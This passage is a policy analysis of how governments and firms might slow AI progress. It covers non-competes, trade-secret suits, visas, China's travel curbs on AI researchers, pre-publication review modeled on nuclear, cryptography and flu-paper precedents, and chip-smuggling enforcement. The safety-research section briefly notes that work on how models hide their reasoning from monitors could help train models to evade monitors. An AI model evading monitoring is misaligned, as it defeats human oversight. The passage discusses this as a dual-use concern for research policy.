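Few people hold this kind of knowledge. The Hoover Institution's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, counts 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers, only 31 of whom worked on all seven. Early computer weather forecasting is a precedent. According to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), the field's pace after the Second World War depended on a small group of researchers, whose moves between countries helped determine where it developed.

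*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traces such moves on a much larger scale, using about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. It links two firms when one has hired an AI worker from the other within five years. But its definition of an AI worker covers 1.2 million people, so it is better evidence of how AI skills spread through the economy than of who can train a frontier model.

Laboratories compete hard for a small number of researchers. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shazeer co-led Google's Gemini models, and Jumper was known for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back from his own start-up.

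### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or starting a competing firm for a set time after leaving. In Britain, employers often combine it with "garden leave", during which they keep paying the person not to work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes terms that kept some senior researchers at London-based Google DeepMind out of the industry for a year. A former employee quoted by Business Today (2025) suggested that employers do not want to sign someone who cannot start for a year.

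A breach is easy to notice because a senior researcher's new job soon becomes public. The cost to a large company is small. At the salaries Anthropic engineers report, keeping 100 departing employees on paid leave for a year would cost $24 million to $31 million.

Mandatory leave between jobs protects a lab's research because the departing researcher's knowledge goes out of date. At the historical pace of progress, algorithms improve 2.8-fold in a year of leave. If AI doubles that pace, they improve as much in six months, so a fixed period of leave protects more as research accelerates.

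California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce non-competes. Since 2024 its law has also forbidden employers to try to enforce them, even if the employee signed the agreement in another state. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in 2024 that would have banned most non-competes nationwide, but a court struck it down, so each state still decides whether to allow them. The laboratories also cannot agree not to hire from one another. In 2010 the Justice Department made six technology companies, including Apple and Google, give up agreements not to solicit each other's staff, and four of them later paid employees $415 million.

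### What happens when states enforce non-competes

The best recent evidence on non-competes comes from changes in state law. In *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*, Smith (2026) interviewed the economists Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall, who studied 26 such changes between 1991 and 2016. They compared states that changed their rules with states that didn't, which avoids the problem with comparing California and Massachusetts, two states that differ in many other ways. An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting by about 14% after five years. The fall was larger for the most novel patents and for venture-backed firms.

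In Ohio, a 2004 court ruling let employers impose non-competes on existing staff without offering anything beyond continued employment. Patenting fell relative to a "synthetic" Ohio that economists built from states with unchanged rules, and inventors moved between Ohio firms far less often.

These results give only limited support for using non-competes to slow AI. Patents are a poor measure of progress at laboratories that keep their training methods secret, and an effect that takes five years to appear is slow compared with a 120-day model cycle. The larger fall among venture-backed firms also suggests that non-competes would hold back new laboratories more than established ones.

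Non-competes can also drive people out of a state. Marx, Singh and Fleming, in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), studied Michigan, which began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Inventors left for states that did not enforce them, especially those whose work had the most impact.

### Lawsuits against leavers and their new employers

Where non-competes are void, companies sue over trade secrets instead. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protections for AI. An employment lawyer says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) that Ontario's ban on non-competes does not remove all the risk of hiring from a rival.

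An employer usually notices a breach by checking download logs or examining a returned laptop, which can reveal copied files but not what a researcher remembers. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge may not stop someone from taking a job, or attach conditions to it, merely because of what that person knows. The employer needs evidence that misuse is likely.

Proving that the new employer took part is harder still. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 over engineers who had moved there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take xAI's secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She did not let xAI amend its complaint again (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). The case had lasted nearly nine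 months, which is more than two model generations.

A laboratory can still sue to make rivals more cautious about whom they hire. Apple and OpenAI are suing each other. Hines (2026) reported OpenAI's claims on 29 November in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*. No ruling on them was known in early December.

### Vetting and visas

Vetting is meant to prevent leaks by screening researchers before they have access to secrets. Employers usually do it, as in the higher levels of RAND's security framework, but the state does it for classified work. Because spies are rare, even a good screen rejects far more innocent people than spies. Suppose five of 5,000 researchers would pass secrets to a foreign government. A screen that catches four of them and rejects 2% of everyone else turns away about 100 innocent researchers. Someone who starts leaking after being hired will pass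 the first check, so employers also need to keep monitoring staff.

Visa rules let a government decide which foreign researchers may enter the country. They also slow moves between American laboratories, because the new employer has to file a petition for a worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled staff. If the US government put model weights under export licensing, the employer might also need a licence to give that worker access to them.

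The case for tighter visas is that the United States trains people who then build a rival's AI. Sheehan and Zhuang tested this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), using a sample of 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

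If the United States had kept out all 100, it would have lost the 87 to stop ten, and many of the 87 would probably have worked in China instead. The ten did matter, since one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI. But to stop him, a visa officer would have had to identify him years before he founded it.

The Hoover study is only weak evidence for the opposite. Most of the DeepSeek authors who had spent five or more years in the United States returned to China, but there were only 13 of them, and because the sample is limited to people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, it leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America. The study's more useful finding is that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so American visa rules could not have affected them.

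China is also keeping more of its graduates. The table combines the NeurIPS samples that Sheehan and Zhuang describe with Economist figures reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The methods may differ between years, so small changes mean little.

| Leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | About 37% |
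| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | Not reported |

Nearly 70% of the researchers in the 2025 data who earned their first degree in China had stayed there, compared with 37% in the 2019 sample. American laboratories would still lose a great deal by shutting out Chinese researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

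### China's limits on travel

China also restricts researchers from leaving. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing anonymous sources, that people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking top researchers to hand over their passports. China had long restricted travel by officials and executives of state companies, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that extending the limits so far into private firms was new. He adds that in April the government told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, and barred the start-up's co-founders from leaving China.

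By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The report said that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families it covered.

A separate, published regulation took effect on 15 September. It lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). People who commit offences abroad that endanger national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. HRIC (2026), a human-rights group, notes that a provincial government can impose this ban once a Chinese embassy or consulate has verified the conduct. China's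 internet regulator said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. The informal approvals go further because they also apply to researchers who are not accused of wrongdoing.

Exit controls are easier to enforce than contracts because border officers check every passport. They stop a researcher from moving abroad for a job, but not from explaining a method on a video call. They may also encourage researchers to leave. According to Bloomberg, as cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave.

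| Control | Who imposes it | How a breach comes to light | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete or paid leave | Employer, where the law allows | The new job becomes public | Salary and a lost year of work |
| Trade-secret suit | Former employer, through a court | Download logs and searches of devices | Legal fees and months of delay |
| Vetting | Employer, or the state for classified work | Monitoring and required disclosures | Innocent people rejected |
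| Visa rules | Immigration authorities | Checks on applications and employers | Researchers who work elsewhere |
| Exit controls | Chinese agencies, with employers' help | Passport checks | Lost freedom and early emigration |

### Do people still matter when agents do the research?

Because these controls mainly slow followers, they do little to a leader's own research loop unless it depends on new recruits.

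Controls on hiring and movement should become less effective at limiting research labour as agents take over the work. Suppose ten of a laboratory's 200 researchers leave. If people do all the research, labour drops by 5%, and software progress slows by about 2.8% under the weights in Tadepalli's model. If agents have increased total research labour tenfold, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, and can stand in for people, the same departures cut labour by 0.5% and slow progress by about 0.3%.

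The opposing view is that agents can't replace researchers, because human judgement about what to try next is now the scarce input. If each researcher directs a share of the agents, losing 5% of the researchers leaves 5% of the agents without useful direction, and progress still slows by 2.8%. Anthropic's tests partly support this view, since models seldom improved on its researchers' strong choices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also still compete for individual scientists, which would make little sense if agents could replace them.

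Human judgement therefore still seems scarce. That may change soon, because models in the same tests were quickly getting better at correcting researchers' bad decisions.

Automation also makes a leaked secret more useful to a rival at first. A recruit who brings a method to a laboratory with 30,000 AI agents can have them applying it within days, whereas a human team might need months. The recruit's knowledge becomes less useful once the agents can rediscover the method themselves in a few weeks. By then, much of the leading laboratory's knowledge will be in code and experiment logs that no departing employee has read in full, so protecting it will depend more on computer security than on employment contracts.

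### Freedom and discrimination

Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. China's controls restrict that right for people who have done nothing wrong, by criteria the government hasn't published, and extend the restriction to relatives who may know no secrets. States have long limited travel by people who hold military secrets, and a defender could argue that a few hundred AI researchers may know things just as dangerous. That argument could justify a narrow rule for people who accept it before they receive the secrets and can appeal to a court, but it does not justify preventing a scientist's children from leaving.

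In the United States, the stronger objection is discrimination. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government. Supporters of vetting reply that foreign intelligence services do pressure people who have family in their home countries. A company can address this risk by applying the same checks to everyone with access to a given secret, whatever their nationality, and by acting on evidence about individuals rather than on their origin, since suspicion based on origin would fall mostly on people like the 87 who stayed.

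Paid leave between jobs is the least harmful of these controls, because it is temporary, compensates the researcher and can apply regardless of nationality. But a year of leave could also keep departing safety researchers from joining regulators and evaluators such as METR, which already struggle to find qualified staff. Any law that lets AI laboratories impose such leave should exempt moves to these organizations.

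## Government review before AI research is published

Publishing a research method gives it to every rival at once. Google researchers did this in 2017 with their paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Under mandatory pre-publication review, researchers would have to show such a paper to the government first, and officials could delay it, remove parts of it or forbid it. As of early December 2026, no American law required this for AI research, although the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, was reportedly considering a similar requirement for cryptography.

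### How a review would run

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) sketches a review as part of a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. Organisations and researchers whose work is close to the forbidden research would submit their results before publication. An inspection body would check the results, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. Scher does not specify which research to forbid. A draft treaty he uses as a framework, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train.

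Under a treaty like that, reviewers look for evidence that someone did forbidden work. A government that only wanted to slow down followers would allow the work but stop the result from spreading. An order against publication would then be harder to justify, because the author would have done nothing wrong.

A law could define the papers it covers by author or by subject. Covering only large developers would keep the number of papers small but miss a lot of relevant research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, which a university group can afford.

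Reviewing a whole subject would mean screening far more papers. NeurIPS alone received over 20,000 submissions in 2025. Suppose 200 of them contain a method worth restricting, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Officials would have to read 1,170 papers, 990 of them harmless, and they would miss 20 that contain such a method. Conference submissions arrive all at once, so if each paper takes an expert a day and the law allows 30 days (about 21 working days), the agency would need about 56 experts.

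In June 2026 the White House chose a 30-day period for voluntary testing of models before release, reportedly after lobbying brought it down from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Even a month matters in a field where papers build on each other quickly. If each new result follows the last by four months, an extra month of review slows that line of open research by 20%.

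After reading a paper, officials might clear it, ask for cuts, hold it for a fixed time, limit it to approved readers or forbid it. The rule would also have to cover talks, blog posts and code, or authors would publish the method there instead. Scher notes that some computer scientists work semi-publicly, in code repositories anyone can read, and would have to stop doing so in high-risk areas.

He also considers making researchers register their plans before they start. This would mostly prevent accidental breaches, but nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so even researchers may not know whether their own paper matters. An official who read the transformer paper in 2017, for example, would have seen a better way to translate between English and German.

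### The hydrogen bomb article

Secrecy has sometimes held back a rival's research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in 1940, before the government asked them to. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite's suitability incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

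After the war, Congress made such secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning the law treats it as classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen working from library books.

The main court test came in 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The court temporarily barred publication on 9 March (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*), and Judge Warren then granted a longer injunction. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*).

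The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, as *The H-Bomb Case* recounts. According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the government admitted in that time that it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as secret as Morland's article and put them on public library shelves. Other newspapers then published the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine printed the article unchanged and claimed that the attempt to suppress it had revealed far more than the article did. Because the government gave up, no appeals court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

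Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research. But anyone who learned how the hydrogen bomb works from Howard Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard. An AI developer that reads about a better training method, by contrast, can try it right away on chips it already owns.

### Secrecy orders on patents

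Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office withholds a patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention if an agency believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". A secrecy order lasts a year, but the government can renew it, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*. The table gives the Patent Office's numbers, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

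| Financial year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives a more recent total of 6,543 orders and says that 18 orders in the 2025 financial year covered inventions in which the government had no stake. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016).

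In 2024 the government lifted fewer than 1% of the orders in force at the start of the year. An official risks nothing by renewing an order but could be blamed for what follows if they lift it, and a reviewer of AI papers would have the same incentive to keep restrictions in place. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders can't tell how widely it applies them.

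The system would catch little AI research, because it acts on patent applications and developers keep their best training methods as trade secrets. A company can avoid an order by not filing.

### Cryptography from 1981 to 2026

In the late 1970s, university mathematicians began publishing ciphers that the NSA could not easily break. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, warned that open research could damage national security. In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise: authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them. The NSA objected to few papers, and some researchers refused to take part. By the 1990s, most cryptographers published without asking the agency.

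The government had more coercive rules for software because export law treated encryption programs as weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. He complained that the licensing rules kept him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 and held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained that speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

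Peter Junger, a law professor, won a similar ruling in 2000 from another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, which held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody reads number by number. A paper written in English has a stronger claim to protection than algorithms or weights.

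The NSA returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. The companies had told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Yet *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards earlier that week, and that outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

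Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for the researchers and seeing any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) adds that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (8 December 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed the reports of a pause.

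A request can achieve more now than it did in 1981, because so few companies have models that can do this work. It also has drawbacks. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans, including their government, more exposed to attack.

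Even so, a short delay is easier to justify for a broken cipher than for a training method. Defenders can replace the cipher, and then the researchers can publish. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. There is no equivalent fix for a method that makes training cheaper, so an order to withhold one has no natural end date.

### The flu papers of 2011 and 2012

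In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams had American government funding. That December, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals delayed publishing the papers, although the board could only advise them.

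The plan depended on giving the full versions to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds, but officials never set up a workable way to do that. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government before sending his paper to an American journal.

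On 29 March 2012, the US government adopted a policy of reviewing risky biological projects when it funds them and while they are under way. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the whole research team knows the method, and reviewers and conference audiences may know it too. AI papers spread faster because authors usually post them online before a journal or conference accepts them.

### What the First Amendment allows

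An order that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a newspaper but suggested that the government could block publication of the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

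Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They think courts would protect academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

A paper that speeds up AI development would rarely meet that test. If a paper cuts training costs by 10%, harm follows only after another company reads it, adapts the method and spends months training a model, and somebody then misuses the model or loses control of it. That harm is neither direct nor immediate, and it also depends on many other papers. The government would have a much better case against instructions that let anyone turn an available model into a tool for attacking hospitals, but publishing those would have little effect on the pace of research.

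Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove that the film was not legally protected. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold approval rules for releasing models on similar grounds, but they do not say the same of research papers. A review law for papers would need at least these safeguards, so the author would have to be free to publish if the government missed its deadline.

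The government has more power to restrict publication by people who have agreed to prepublication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had published a book without first submitting it to the agency, as his contract required. The Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. An AI researcher who accepts a clearance to work with secret data could face similar treatment. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that even this narrow system has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts.

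Conditions on funding are less likely to hold up in court. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded project. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause that would have required Stanford researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. A condition is more likely to survive if it applies only to a project with a clear security purpose and the researchers know about it before they accept the money.

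Funding conditions also mostly affect the wrong researchers, because universities depend on federal grants while the leading developers can pay for their own research. A developer might accept review in return for a defence contract or access to classified data, but it could refuse both and remain free to publish.

### How American policy treats fundamental research

The presidential directive NSDD-189 has set the default for university science since 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, those results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, preferably before it begins. Officials are not supposed to leave research unclassified and still bar its publication.

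Ordinary classification doesn't cover private AI research, because it applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. Export rules also exempt published information and fundamental research that its authors intend to publish. Research that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons doesn't count as fundamental research, so these exemptions favor researchers who publish their work.

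A president could replace the directive, since it is not a statute, but that would only remove an obstacle within the executive branch. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could classify private AI research in general, and that law would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

### What laboratories publish now

Early proposals for restraint in AI publishing were voluntary and concerned misuse. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months, citing the risk of fake text. In 2020 NeurIPS asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work. The Partnership on AI cited both experiments when it urged research leaders to consider possible harms earlier and urged conferences to expand peer review to cover those harms.

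Competition has since done far more to keep methods secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, six times as long as a 30-day government review. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that developers increasingly leave algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons.

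Developers of open-weight models still publish a good deal. DeepSeek published R1's method, and other Chinese companies release technical reports along with their weights. Even these publications usually leave out the training data.

Mandatory review would therefore change little at the leading American laboratories, which already withhold most of what a reviewer would want to stop. It would also not slow their own research, because a company can use its unpublished methods immediately. The rule would mainly affect universities, small firms and American developers that publish to attract users or staff. Review could matter if a leading laboratory decided to publish a major method to undercut a rival, as DeepSeek did with R1. But a law that covered only large developers would handle that case without subjecting every university to review.

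### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Most supporters of review would want to exempt safety research, which is difficult because the same result can often make AI both safer and more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to teach AI systems goals that people find hard to write down, and the technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Regulators can use a test of how well models do AI research to track how fast that work is being automated, but developers can also use it as a score to improve. A paper on how models hide their reasoning from monitors helps people build better monitors, but might also help someone train a model to evade them.

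If researchers could claim the safety exemption themselves, many would add a paragraph about safety to their capability papers to qualify. If officials decided, they would have to guess how other people would use the result. They could test whether the method improves performance with the same amount of compute, but that may require a large training run that neither a university nor the agency can afford. A more practical rule would allow publication by default and require officials to identify the specific passage they want to delay and explain the danger.

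Delay also does more damage in safety research, because safety researchers mostly want other people to copy their work. If a researcher finds that a common monitoring method fails, every company that relies on the method needs to know. An agency could warn the large developers privately during the review, but small firms and independent researchers would not get the warning. Officials might also be slow to clear a paper that embarrassed them or criticised a company the government depended on. Scher warns that governments could misuse such restrictions to suppress legitimate research.

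The companies rely on open criticism in other fields. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their code-breaking work by pointing out that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Claims that a model is safe need to be tested in the same way, and people can do little to help if they aren't allowed to publish their attempts.

### Publication from other countries

US government review could not stop a laboratory in Beijing, Paris or Toronto from posting the same method. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that the NSA's plans for cryptography would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". His objection is stronger for training methods because more groups are working on them. Scher estimates that what outsiders can learn from the open-source community may be only several months behind the frontier.

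International teams make review harder to enforce. If an American and a Canadian write a paper together, the Canadian may be able to post it from Toronto while the American waits for permission. A law could forbid the American to share the results with the Canadian, but that would end most joint research. The Reuters sources described a related fear among foreign cryptographers at American companies, that the government might classify their work and then bar them from seeing it.

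Supporters of review can reply that a one-sided rule might still help the United States, because American developers could keep reading Chinese papers while Chinese developers lost access to some American ones. The advantage would last only as long as Chinese companies kept publishing, and they might stop once American researchers had nothing to offer in return. The leading laboratories could manage without the Chinese papers because they have their own unpublished methods, but university researchers would lose much of their information about how current models work.

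## How enforceable these levers are compared with chip controls

The US government can make advanced chips much harder for a laboratory in Beijing to buy, but it can't stop that laboratory from publishing a training method. The few companies that make advanced chips depend on American technology, so orders to a handful of suppliers affect buyers all over the world. None of the other levers is as enforceable abroad. But some restricted chips still get through, which shows that buyers with billions of dollars to spend can partly evade a rule about physical goods.

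### Smuggled and rented chips

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. American officials suspected that it had also shipped some to China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even so, the auditors could measure how much was missing, which nobody could do for stolen training methods.

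Enforcement was slow. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. The department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, then held up the listing for months. By November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

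On 8 December, prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, with financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging the servers' shipment to China. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Shao and one of his two co-defendants are fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

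The charges extend a case from March, which the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's auditors. One defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to change the labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas and their boxes before a later inspection by the Commerce Department. No court has yet tested these allegations.

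Trade statistics suggest that such cases are part of a larger flow. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs figures often disagree, and these include ordinary servers that are legal to sell. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which fits AI servers much better than ordinary ones. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

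Renting may matter more than smuggling in the long run because it needs no false documents. In October, ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relayed an estimate that Chinese companies were renting foreign computing power equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips and would rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. BIS's November rule now restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data centre, or group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

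### The four tests applied to each lever

The table rates each lever on whether outsiders can see a breach, trace it to someone, act in time and reach whoever is responsible. The ratings are judgements of the situation in December 2026. Approval rules and publication review are only proposals, so their ratings describe how enforceable they would be if a government adopted them.

| Lever | Visibility | Attribution | Speed | Jurisdiction |
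|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Fair: inspectors can count chips, but replicas may fool them | Fair: serial numbers identify chips, but front companies hide buyers | Fair: officials can block a shipment at once, but cases take years | Good: the few suppliers depend on American technology |
| Reports on internal use | Fair: a late report is obvious, a misleading one is not | Good: a named company files it | Poor: it arrives after the research | Fair: it binds developers within the state's or country's reach |
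| Approval and waiting periods | Poor: only the company's logs show an early start | Good: one developer controls the model | Good: the duty applies before research begins | Fair: foreign rivals need not wait |
| Outside evaluators | Good: they can read logs and question staff | Good: logs link a model to a task | Fair: they can warn within days but not stop the work | Poor: they still need the company's invitation |
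| Whistleblowers | Fair: insiders see a breach but may stay silent | Good: they may know who gave the order | Fair: a tip can come within days, but protection takes months | Fair: their rights depend on where they work |
| Liability | Poor: research usually injures nobody | Poor: causation is hard to prove | Poor: courts take months or years | Fair: it works on defendants with local assets |
| Security for weights and secrets | Poor: the owner still has what a thief copied | Poor: theft can look like rediscovery | Fair: locks work at once, but prosecutions take years | Fair: it binds the developer, not a thief abroad |
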